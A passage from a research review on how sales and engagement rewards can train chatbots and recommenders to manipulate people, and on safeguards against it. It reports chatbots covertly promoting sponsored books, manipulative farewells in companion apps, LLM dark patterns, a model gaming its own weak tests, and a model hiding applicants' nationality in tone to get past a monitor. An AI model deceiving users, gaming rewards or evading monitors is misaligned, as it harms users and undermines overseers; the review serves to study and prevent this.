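| Chatbot instructed to promote sponsored books | 61.2% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Same, without labels but with an instruction to hide the promotion | 40.7% |

The conversation added little unless the model was promoting particular books. Its most effective technique was probably to play down the other books by adding warnings or describing them flatly. It rarely made things up. Only 22.3% of people who talked to the promoting chatbot noticed any bias. The five models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, were about equally good at promoting the books.

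Participants could then trade their book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that the chatbots created real conviction. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because most people in every group preferred the dollar, and those who kept a book couldn't compare it with the better one the chatbot had played down. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups whose chatbot promoted books (roughly one in seven of those who had kept theirs), but by only 1.2 points in the search group.

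Counting only kept purchases worked as a safeguard in the headphone example because customers found out about the lie. But Salvi and colleagues' readers didn't find out about the promotion until the researchers told them, so a reward for sponsored books that people kept would still have favored the promoting chatbot.

### When opinions and actions come apart

Most persuasion experiments measure what people say they believe. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) also measured what people did. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, chatbots tried to get participants to sign a real petition on a subject such as animal welfare or child poverty. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate page. The chatbots were instructed not to reveal that they were trying to persuade anyone.

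The share of people who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher in the first experiment and 19.7 points higher in the second than among people who chatted about a neutral topic. But the versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Of these strategies, giving facts about the issue changed opinions most but increased signing least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act increased signing by 21.2 points, asking for a series of growing commitments by 20.6, and letting the model combine all the strategies by 23.7.

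The correlations are uncertain because there were only eight strategies. A measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The differences between strategies were also fairly small, and even the least effective one increased signing a lot. Still, presenting facts ranked first for changing opinions and last for increasing signatures, which is hard to explain if opinion change is what leads people to sign. The likely reason, the researchers found, is that opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signatures came mostly from people who already supported it.

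Training a model to change people's opinions is therefore likely to produce a different system from training it to change their actions. Rewarding changes in opinion favors a model that gives many claims to people who disagree, while rewarding changes in action favors one that finds people who already partly want to do something and gets them to commit. Such a model could help someone who keeps putting off signing a petition, but it could also get a wavering gambler to buy another ticket. Tests that measure only opinions could miss this influence, because the model wouldn't need to change anyone's mind.

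Other experiments found mixed effects on actions. Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with professional fundraisers whose firm had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The fundraisers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the chatbot by 21.3 pence. The chatbot used facts here too, but these were about what a donation achieves, so information about an action can move people to take it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) found that a model did no better than one-sided information cards at getting people to donate to a political cause, buy a trial of a food supplement or consult a health adviser, although it did better at getting them to sign a petition.

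| Action | Effect of the AI | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Sign a real petition | +12.8 and +19.7 points | Chat on a neutral topic |
| Give part of a bonus to the petition's sponsor | +4.9% of the bonus | Chat on a neutral topic |
| Give part of £1 to Save the Children | +21.3 pence | Chat on a neutral topic |
| Choose a sponsored book | +34.4 points | Chatbot that described books neutrally |
| Keep the chosen book instead of $1 | No clear effect | Search and neutral chatbot |
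| Donate to a political cause | No clear effect | One-sided information cards |
| Buy a supplement trial or consult a health adviser | No clear effect | One-sided information cards |

These actions were all small. Participants spent a bonus they had just received or a minute of their time, in a study that paid them to take part. None of the experiments measured real votes or showed that a short conversation can get someone to spend a lot of money or change a daily habit.

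### The case for modest effects

People in these studies had agreed to discuss a set subject with a chatbot, which they may never do in daily life. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion during everyday use by building a chatbot service and recruiting 3,160 registered US voters to use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot began arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It did so only when the topic came up naturally, and at most once in a conversation. Other participants used the normal chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation.

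The hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, though the 1-point shift could be chance. One reason the hidden persuasion had less effect is that the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the participants it was meant to persuade had seen it mention basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the service, which raised the share to 60% by the end.

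A lack of openings can't fully explain the difference, though, because a passing remark is also weaker than an argument. If the hidden persuasion had no effect on the 40% who never encountered it, its effect on the rest was about 0.057 standard deviations, still only a sixth of the open conversation's effect. Timing also exaggerates the difference, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect right after it ended, while many of the hidden remarks were days or weeks old when their effect was measured.

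Effects on opinions fade. In the 2025 political experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the chatbots' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 to 0.4. The charity conversations had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later.

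For many behavioral rewards, it hardly matters if a persuasive effect fades. An effect that lasts ten minutes is enough for a purchase or a signature, which is logged as a success. Fading matters more for elections, where the opinion has to last until people vote, and for rewards based on retention, where one conversation has to bring someone back weeks later.

Velez and colleagues have strong evidence that a general chatbot would struggle to change political views in secret. Their result is less reassuring about a shop's assistant, because customers bring up buying themselves, or about a companion app that delays goodbyes, because every conversation gives it an opportunity. The service in this experiment followed fixed instructions. A system that learned from users' behavior could find out which remarks worked and when to make them, although it would need a lot of data to detect effects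 this small.

### Behavior change that people want

Dezfouli and colleagues trained a second version of their trustee in the same way, but rewarded it most when the two players ended the game with equal totals. This version also steered people by adjusting repayments. It repaid more, people invested more as the rounds went on, and the gap between the players' earnings was smaller than with either the selfish version or random play. So a system can learn to influence people, and be rewarded for the result, without harming them. The fair version's influence was still covert, because its partners didn't know what it was steering them toward.

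The same method can choose the prompts that get people to exercise or take their medication. A person who signs up for reminders knows about the influence and agrees to it, so it counts as persuasion in Carroll and colleagues' terms. The reward can also be close to what the person wants, because people usually install these apps to walk more or miss fewer doses, while a purchase is only sometimes good for the customer.

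Even so, the reward alone doesn't keep such a system honest. For example, an app might be rewarded when a patient opens a pill bottle with a sensor in the cap. Training would then favor a false message that the doctor is watching if it worked better than a plain reminder. If clinicians write all the messages in advance and include only honest ones, the system can learn only which to send and when. A language model that writes its own reminders could learn to write false ones.

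The sensor also records only that the bottle was opened. An app that sends a message every five minutes might get people to open the bottle just to stop the messages, without taking a pill. A blood test would show more reliably whether they took the medication, but the results would arrive weeks later and the test would cost far more. A patient with bad side effects may have a good reason to stop, but an app rewarded only for doses would keep trying to persuade them to continue.

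## Evidence from research on dark patterns

Shopping sites and apps steered customers through page design long before they could do it through conversation. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010 for tricks that get people to buy or sign up for things they didn't mean to. Three plain examples are:

- False scarcity: a shop writes "only 2 left" beside a product when its warehouse is full.
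- Hard cancellation: a subscription takes one click to start, but the customer has to phone the company to end it.
- Guilt-laden refusal: a pop-up offers a discount in return for an email address, and the button for declining reads "No thanks, I hate saving money."

False scarcity is covert because it works only on customers who don't know how much is really in stock. The other two are visible to customers and work by making refusal tiring or embarrassing.

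Definitions of dark patterns differ on whether the effect must be intended. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) defines them partly by what designers do "knowingly". *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a study of chatbots, also includes manipulation that emerges from training without anyone designing it. The broader definition fits behavioral rewards better, because a company can end up with a dark pattern just by keeping whatever sells.

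### How testing can select a dark pattern

An A/B test of a web page shows the company how much it sold with each version, but not why one version did better.

Suppose a shop tests ten notices for a product page. Nine are accurate, but the tenth falsely reads "almost gone" because its writer used an old stock list. Suppose the accurate notices change measured sales by amounts that vary around zero, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and the false one varies just as much but adds two points on average. The false notice will then win about 67% of such tests, compared with 10% if it had no effect. The shop can therefore end up deceiving customers without anyone intending to, if staff keep the winner without asking why it won. Similarly, outer-loop selection keeps a model for its score, regardless of how the model got it.

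This account is plausible, but for shopping websites the evidence for it is indirect. The best survey also found a lot of deliberate deception.

### Dark patterns on shopping sites

For *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Mathur, Acar and colleagues wrote a program that visited about 53,000 product pages on about 11,000 popular English-language shopping sites, put products in the cart and went to the checkout. Software grouped similar pieces of text, and the researchers searched the groups for dark patterns. They found 1,818 instances on 1,254 of the sites (11.1%).

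| Pattern | Instances | Instances the researchers could show to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Low-stock message | 632 | 17 |
| Countdown timer | 393 | 157 |
| Message about other shoppers' activity | 313 | 29 |
| Guilt-laden refusal | 169 | Not applicable |
| Hard cancellation | 31 | Not applicable |

The true numbers are probably higher. The program read only text, so it missed tricks that depend on color or layout, and it never bought anything, so it missed any that appear after a purchase. This second gap probably matters most for hard cancellation. One site in the survey told customers they could cancel at any time, but disclosed only in its terms that they had to phone to do so.

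The researchers revisited sites every four hours for five days to look for false claims. They counted a timer as deceptive if it restarted with the same offer or ran out while the offer stayed open. The other 615 low-stock messages may have been true, or false in ways the researchers couldn't detect from outside.

The false messages were often clearly deliberate, since sites ran code written to produce them. Of the 17 sites with fake stock figures, 16 lowered the number on a fixed schedule and one picked it at random. Most of the sites with fake activity messages also made up their figures, using methods such as random numbers, for example to show how many people were "currently viewing" a product. Mathur and colleagues identified 22 outside companies that supplied activity messages to shops, and one advertised that its software "will create fake orders of the selected products". The researchers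 consider these deceptive practices plainly illegal in the United States and the European Union.

Deliberate design and selection can also work together. A supplier may write a fake message on purpose, and a shop may install it and keep it because sales go up. In the survey, dark patterns were more common on more popular sites. This may be because those sites run more tests, or because large shops buy more marketing software. The survey didn't include companies' test records, so it can't show how often shops kept a pattern because of test results.

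On a website, somebody has to write the misleading message before a test can select it. Language models generate their own variations, so training can reinforce a misleading one that no person wrote or read.

### Mild and aggressive designs

In slides also titled *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Strahilevitz (2022) told California's privacy regulator that a dark pattern's prevalence suggests that it works but doesn't prove it. Luguri and Strahilevitz had measured effectiveness in experiments on large samples of American adults, weighted to match the census.

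In the first experiment, participants answered survey questions for about ten minutes and then were offered a dubious data-protection service. One group could simply accept or decline. A second group saw mild dark patterns, such as a "recommended" label on the accept button. A third group saw aggressive ones, which made them go through several more screens before they could refuse.

| Design | Signed up |
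|---|---|
| No dark patterns | 11.3% |
| Mild | 25.8% |
| Aggressive | 41.9% |

Less educated participants were more susceptible to the mild design than well-educated ones. The aggressive design provoked a strong backlash and left people angrier, but the mild one caused no comparable reaction. When the offer came with dark patterns, its price had no detectable effect on how many people accepted it.

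A reward that counts only sign-ups favors the aggressive design. The mild design does best once the company also counts the customers it loses. If losing a customer costs as much as a sign-up earns, the aggressive design loses its advantage when it drives away 16 more people per 100 than the mild one. The mild design still gets 14.5 more sign-ups per 100 people than the honest offer, with hardly any backlash in the data. A company that monitors complaints may therefore move from aggressive to mild manipulation and stop there. The mild manipulation would still disproportionately affect people with less education.

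The second experiment compared individual tactics. Hiding information, asking trick questions and obstructing refusal worked best. Messages telling people to act immediately didn't increase purchases. This is some evidence against the idea that testing explains what shops do, because countdown timers and limited-time messages made up 26% of the instances in the 2019 survey, and careful testing should have removed them if they didn't work. Shops may be copying each other or reading too much into noisy tests. Deadlines may also be more effective for selling discounted shoes than for selling data protection.

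Luguri and Strahilevitz's results are strong evidence that dark patterns change what people do, and that an optimizer would gain from finding them. But the researchers wrote all the designs themselves, so the experiments did not test whether a system would learn to produce dark patterns.

### Dark patterns in language models

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen et al., 2025) tested 14 language models from 2023 and 2024 with 660 prompts written to elicit six kinds of dark patterns. Three of the tested models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) judged all the responses, including their own. They found dark patterns in 48% of the conversations on average, from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

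| Behavior | What the judges looked for | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text when asked to summarize or rephrase it | 79% |
| User retention | Trying to build a friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content on request | 55% |
| Anthropomorphization | Suggesting that the chatbot is a person | 35% |
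| Brand bias | Favoring the developer's own products | 29% |
| Sycophancy | Dishonestly reinforcing the user's views | 13% |

These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because the prompts were adversarial. The categories are also broad. A bad summary could count as sneaking even if the model only misunderstood the text, and the categories include producing harmful content on request, which doesn't steer anyone.

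Models from the same developer had similar rates. Kran and colleagues suggest that this may reflect each company's values and attitude to safety, but models from one company also share training data and methods. The paper's abstract states that some models are "explicitly designed" to favor their developers' products. The experiment looked only at outputs, so it can't establish that the models were designed this way. A high retention score also isn't evidence that a model was trained on return visits, because a model could learn to act like a friend by imitating human conversations, or from raters who like warm replies.

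Shi and colleagues studied whether people notice dark patterns in chatbot replies. They interviewed 34 regular chatbot users under 30 about 11 scenarios based on real incidents. Each scenario had two replies to the same message, one with a dark pattern and one without.

Whether participants recognized manipulation depended heavily on the dark pattern used. When a chatbot answered a question about bedroom lighting by recommending products with prices, 31 participants found the reply manipulative. Only 19 objected to an answer padded to prolong the conversation, and 17 to excessive flattery. Some participants liked the manipulative replies. One called it "heart-warming" when the chatbot congratulated a user who had stopped taking medication.

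Real users would probably notice less, because the participants saw both replies side by side and the interviewer asked whether either seemed manipulative. The researchers wrote the replies themselves, so the interviews contain no evidence about how training produces such patterns, but they do show that flattery and padding would often get past a filter based on user complaints. Both are also likely to raise engagement.

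### When users say goodbye

Companion apps offer a clearer test of a behavioral reward, because their users often say when they are about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found explicit goodbyes in 12% to 23% of conversations across three datasets, and in more than half of the longest conversations.

They then tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations per app, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion and then saying goodbye. Two of the researchers checked whether each reply to the goodbye used emotional manipulation, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something.

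| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The widely quoted average of 37% leaves out Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. With Flourish included, it is 31%.

De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect on people by having 1,161 adults talk to a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. Participants could then leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these manipulative replies or a neutral farewell and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it.

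| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterward | Seconds spent afterward | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids leaving | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Asks why the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Claims to exist only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

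The paper's headline figure, up to 14 times more messages, comes from the second row. The ratio is large because people hardly ever write anything after an ordinary farewell. In absolute terms, the hook added three or four messages and about 80 seconds.

The hook was the most effective reply and the only one with no sign of backlash on any measure. With the data-protection service, a company had to choose between more sign-ups and less anger, but the hook requires no such tradeoff. A reward for messages would therefore favor the hook even if it included a penalty for lost customers.

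In some of the extra messages, users complained that the companion was creepy or asked whether it was threatening them. In 75% of the continued conversations that the researchers examined, users said again that they wanted to leave. A reward that counts messages gives these messages the same credit as any others.

Asking people for their opinion gives a different result. In a third experiment with 1,160 people, the hook again produced many more messages, but participants who got it didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more than those who got an ordinary farewell. In the quitting experiment, people who read the hook also rated it as more manipulative than the neutral farewell, even though it didn't make them want to quit. Training on message counts would therefore strongly favor the hook, training on expected enjoyment would neither favor nor discourage it much, and training on manipulation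 ratings would discourage it. Nobody trained a model on any of these signals, but these results are some of the best evidence that behavioral and approval rewards can diverge.

All these measurements come from a single session or from what people said they would do. They can't show whether the hook brings people back the next day, or whether it still works the tenth time, so a reward for thirty-day retention might favor an ordinary farewell over one with a hook.

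### Did engagement training cause the farewells?

De Freitas and colleagues say they don't know whether the apps' farewells come from optimization, developers' instructions or an unintended effect of fine-tuning. Rewarding replies that keep users talking could directly produce such farewells. The simplest rule in Chai's 2023 system counted any reply that the user answered as a success. Under that rule, "take care" after a user's goodbye nearly always counts as a failure, while "before you go" often counts as a success.

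Chai's developers had described choosing replies by predicted engagement, yet Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five apps that used them. Its system may have changed by 2025, and the other companies may use similar rewards without publishing them. Still, the comparison doesn't support the idea that engagement rewards explain the differences between apps.

Role-play is another possible cause. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters that the apps displayed. A character described as a possessive boyfriend may refuse to let the user leave because the model is following the description. Users' behavior could still play a part, because clingy characters may become popular by keeping people talking, and the app may then show them to more users. In that case, users' behavior would affect which characters are shown without training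 the model.

Flourish's score of zero shows that a companion doesn't have to manipulate people when they leave. The researchers reasonably take this as support for their view that an app's purpose influences its behavior. But Flourish differs from the others in its audience, instructions and business model, so one such app isn't enough to isolate the effect of the reward.

### Chatbots that carry advertising

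AI companies have begun putting sponsored content into chats, after earlier calling such advertising a "last resort". In Salvi and colleagues' 2026 bookshop experiment, chatbots promoted randomly chosen "sponsored" books. Unlike an ad on a web page, this kind of promotion comes from the same system that answers the customer's question and writes the description of every product.

When the researchers told chatbots to promote certain books, the chatbots described those books in 67 more words on average than the others and tailored the descriptions to the customer much more often. Adding "Sponsored" labels barely changed this, and the chatbots sometimes presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. The labels showed customers which books were sponsored, but the chatbots still gave the other books flat descriptions and extra warnings.

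Telling the chatbots to hide the promotion reduced sponsored choices by 20.5 per 100 people and reduced the number who noticed bias by 7.7, to 14.6. Hiding it would therefore benefit a company only if each customer who noticed cost the company at least as much as about 2.7 sponsored choices earn. A reward for sponsored choices alone would favor the more obvious promotion, while a heavy penalty for customers who notice could teach a model to hide it.

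Customers' satisfaction ratings wouldn't reveal the problem. People who used any of the chatbots, including those that promoted books, rated the experience higher than people who used the search page, although they were no more confident that their book suited them.

These chatbots were following instructions, so the experiment shows that current models can sell this way and that it works, but it doesn't show that a sales reward would teach them to do it. The Javo sales agent did learn from sales conversations, and its auditors found almost no banned pressure tactics such as false urgency. But auditors checking for false urgency wouldn't notice a chatbot that describes one book warmly and the next one flatly. To detect that, they would have to compare how the chatbot describes the same product when the shop earns more from it and when it earns less.

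## Safeguards in the training process

An audit can find manipulation only after a model has learned it. Developers can also change the training so that manipulation earns less reward. Each such change blocks only some of the ways an output can affect the reward.

| Safeguard | What stops paying | How researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the judgment after the outcome is known | False promises that the outcome exposes | Trained with simulated judges, then tested on 200 people |
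| Count an action only if an informed judge approves of the output | Tactics the judge recognizes | Similar filters, on simulated users |
| Give no credit for reward gained by changing the person | Deliberately reshaping tastes or beliefs | Simulated recommender |
| Reward only the current step, plus an overseer's forecast | Plans that pay off several steps later | Language models writing code and handling loans, without users |
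| Penalize shifts in preferences | Moving people far from where they would have gone anyway | Simulated recommender |
| Hide users' traits from the model | Tactics aimed at a recognizable minority | Simulated users, who gave themselves away in conversation |

### Waiting for the outcome

In the headphone example, training favors honesty if it rewards only purchases that customers keep and enough misled customers return their headphones. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to judgments. Someone who rates an assistant right after a conversation is partly rating what they expect to happen next, and the assistant can inflate those expectations. In the paper's method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the judge learns what happened before giving a judgment.

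Researchers trained small Llama models to advise customers in a shop, among other settings. The assistant saw the prices and eight features of three products. The customer needed one particular feature, such as an 8K screen, and had to ask about it. A larger Llama model played the customer, chose a product or none, and compared pairs of conversations. One assistant learned from comparisons made right after the conversation, and another from comparisons made once the customer knew whether the product met the requirement.

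A model simulates the outcome, so nobody has to wait for a real one. The assistant can't change the reported outcome by describing the product falsely, because the model doesn't need the conversation as input. The simulation may contain errors, but the assistant gains nothing by trying to influence them.

When the assistant was trained on immediate judgments, simulated customers grew more satisfied while their results got worse. In one conversation, none of the products had an 8K screen. The assistant trained on immediate judgments said that two did, while the one trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

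Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of assistant on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants picked questions from a menu, read answers the models had written in advance, and decided whether to buy. In the table, true utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For buying one with the feature, it is the lowest price of any such product divided by the price paid.

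| Measure | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The ratings right after the conversation were almost equal, so a company that asked for feedback at the end of each chat would have missed the difference. The effect is large, and this is the only one of these safeguards with results from real people. But a language model supplied all the judgments used in training. The products were also imaginary, and participants learned within minutes whether theirs had the one feature they needed. Real customers may take months to discover a problem, or never discover it.

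Hindsight also couldn't show participants that they had missed a suitable product, because those who bought nothing got no further information. An assistant that wrongly talks people out of buying would therefore cause no visible regret, much like the chatbot that steered travelers away from booking after its booking tool had failed.

Regret can also fade without any help from the assistant. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, mainly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. Suppose that, as a result, a quarter of the customers who would have returned their headphones keep them instead. The share of customers who buy and keep the headphones then rises from 9.5% to 9.6% after the honest reply and from 8% to 10% after the lie about stock, so training would again favor the lie.

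Learning from late signals also takes more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting that 16% of customers buy after one reply and 10% after another, a company needs about 500 customers for each reply. To have the same chance of detecting that a reply cuts the share of customers who feel regret a month later from 20% to 19.5%, it needs about 100,000 for each. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this problem and notes that training tends to follow whatever signal is plentiful. It still argues that AI companies should offer an optional mode trained for long-term well-being, using signals such as reduced regret and progress toward the user's goals. Users could choose whether the assistant carries out requests, thinks along with them or challenges them, and could overrule its objections. The paper reports no experiment testing this proposal. *Alignment Myopia in Generative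 AI* (2026) also calls for signals collected over months and years, and says developers must state explicitly whose welfare they are optimizing and over what period.

### Counting a sale only if a judge approves

A company can reward purchases without rewarding every way of getting them. It can count a purchase only if an informed judge approves of the reply that led to it. A weighted sum of purchases and the judge's approval is more common, but it is a much weaker safeguard.

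Suppose a sale is worth 1 point. The judge has accurate information on the stock and on the safety record of the customer's old headphones, and rejects any reply that misstates either. The sales rates are invented for this example.

| Reply | Chance of a sale | Weighted sum: lose 0.05 if rejected | Weighted sum: lose 0.15 if rejected | Sale counts only if approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
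| "Only two left" | 16% | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0 |
| "Your old pair is a fire risk" | 30% | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 |

With the small penalty, both lies score higher than honesty. Tripling the penalty is enough to discourage the lie about stock, but the lie about fire still scores higher than honesty because it produces enough sales to offset the penalty for the judge's disapproval. The developer could raise the penalty until no sale can offset it, but that amounts to counting only approved sales. Meta's training on "Love" reactions led to the same kind of tradeoff in a live product.

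A trained model can give replies that never receive any reward. Suppose the starting model gives the honest reply and the unrewarded lie about stock equally often. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.05, the best policy would still lie in 12% of replies. A developer who wants none of these lies has to block rejected replies before customers see them.

The rule also depends on how well the judge detects lies. If the judge misses lies at random, the lie about stock earns more than honesty only when the judge misses more than 62.5% of such lies, and the lie about fire only when it misses more than a third. But training favors the lies the judge tends to miss, which is probably why Williams and colleagues' chatbots became subtler when a judge vetoed harmful conversations.

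Customers can't be the judges, because some of them like being misled. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) analyzes which features of a reply raise or lower the reward from simulated users who can be exploited. Hedging and deflection lowered the reward when users wanted encouragement, as did refusals and caution on political questions. Requiring these users' approval would block some of the most responsible replies. An independent judge needs stock lists, safety notices and enough time to check every training reply against them. Even then, the model will learn to give whichever approved reply sells best, which may be a pushy one.

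### No credit for changing people

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) aims to remove a system's incentive to manipulate people, so that stopping manipulation doesn't depend on a judge recognizing it. The paper calls part of a situation "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it, as with a person's political beliefs. The method scores each action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have after some default action, so any reward the system gains by changing that part doesn't count.

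In one illustration, a robot wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the path, and the robot could push them into the river. An ordinary robot pushes them in to get the 10 points. The new method treats the person's position as delicate and scores every plan as if they had stayed on the path. The short way earns nothing when the person is blocking it, so the robot takes the long one. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the robot takes the short way.

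The result depends on the choice of default. The simplest default is to score everything by the person's current tastes, which amounts to the initial reward described earlier and can lock people into those tastes. A better default is a forecast of how the person's tastes would develop if the system left them alone. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, he would recover on his own after one step, so the best plan is to show him conspiracy material once and then stop. Over three steps, this plan scores 100 + 10 + 10 = 120 points, compared with −80 for leaving him alone from the start.

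Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site. They treated users' interests as delicate but not users' loyalty, because they assumed that a site may earn loyalty through good service. The method slowed the drift in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and it added less than 15% to training time.

Training that removes a system's incentive to change people doesn't prevent it from changing them as a side effect. In one simulation, this method didn't stop users' interests from drifting. The simulated users become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed them, and accurate ones changed them faster. The method is safe only if such side effects are mostly harmless, which is hard to prove.

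The method also needs facts that no experiment can provide. To compute the score over several steps, a developer has to know what the same person would have done after a recommendation if their tastes had developed differently. A simulation can calculate this, but for real users the developer has to rely on assumptions. Someone also has to decide what counts as delicate, which is a moral choice. If a shop treats all of a customer's beliefs as delicate, its assistant gets no credit for a sale that follows either a true recall notice or a lie about stock. The method therefore suits a news feed better than a sales assistant, whose job is largely to change what customers believe.

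### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Shortening the horizon also removes the incentive for slow influence, but it makes a system worse at anything that requires planning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a later paper with the same first author, try to keep the planning without the incentive. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for rewards that arrive later. In their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, an action earns only

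immediate reward + the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later.

The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. A companion chatbot could earn approval for helping a user plan a difficult week if that looks useful to the overseer. It would get no credit if the user then opened the app more often the following month, so training would not reward it for building a habit to increase use.

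In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task, then wrote code and earned more reward when the code passed more of those tests. A grader scored the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests that almost any code would pass. Its reward rose, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. Under the same scoring rules, the model trained with the new method earned less reward but wrote better code.

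In another experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision, while a monitor penalized any mention of it. The model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the rewritten text with ordinary training, but not with the new method. For example, after ordinary training it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

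Farquhar and colleagues then had the overseer estimate a summary's usefulness by passing it to a fixed copy of the model and checking how good the resulting decision was, instead of judging the summary itself. The summaries again carried the hidden nationality, because those that did led to higher-scoring decisions. The researchers conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan looks good in advance and not on how it turns out.

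They therefore disagree directly with Liang and colleagues, whose results depend on showing judges the outcome, but the two papers address different failures. Hindsight exposes a false claim about a television, which misleads someone in a single step, so a shop that gives one-off advice has good reason to use it. Hindsight is riskier when a system has many steps in which to influence the outcome it will be judged on, including the judge's own preferences. If a companion app asks users after a year whether they are glad they stayed, its training may reward whatever made them attached to it.

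The approach doesn't prevent tricks that work in one step, such as flattery or a hook that keeps a user from leaving, and the model still has an incentive to make its actions look useful to the overseer. It also gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues developed it for systems much more capable than those of early 2025. They did not recommend it for the early 2025 systems, for which they preferred closer monitoring.

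### Limiting how far people shift

Some influence is welcome, so a developer may prefer to limit it rather than remove every incentive for it. In their recommender simulation, Carroll and colleagues added two terms to the reward for engagement. One scored the chosen items by the user's original preferences. The other scored them by the preferences the user would have developed with a random feed, which stood in for having no recommender. All three terms had equal weight.

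| Preferences used to score the items | Long-horizon recommender, engagement only | With the two extra terms |
|---|---|---|
| The users' preferences at each moment (engagement) | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The users' preferences at the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| The preferences users would have developed with a random feed | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The last two scores rose, as expected, because the second recommender trained on them. The 30% drop in engagement is a more useful result. The paper calls this drop slight, but a company that depends on advertising probably wouldn't. The method worked almost as well when the recommender trained on a model of users fitted to 7,500 logged sequences of choices, without access to the rules behind the simulation. The three scores were then 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43. Companies have logs like these, so the method could in principle run on real data.

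This approach faces considerable obstacles. The model has to infer preferences from choices, which requires an assumption about how people choose. A random feed is an odd baseline for how preferences would change naturally. The penalty also applies to good changes, such as a user discovering jazz. And because the objective is a weighted sum, a large enough gain in engagement can still outweigh the penalty for an unwanted shift.

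In their later paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues propose a strict rule that avoids this last problem. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if every version of the person that could come about likes it at least as much as inaction. Let EU_θ(π) be the total reward expected from policy π, as judged by the person in state θ. The rule requires

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ.

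If several policies pass, the developer picks one that can't be made better for one version of the person without making it worse for another.

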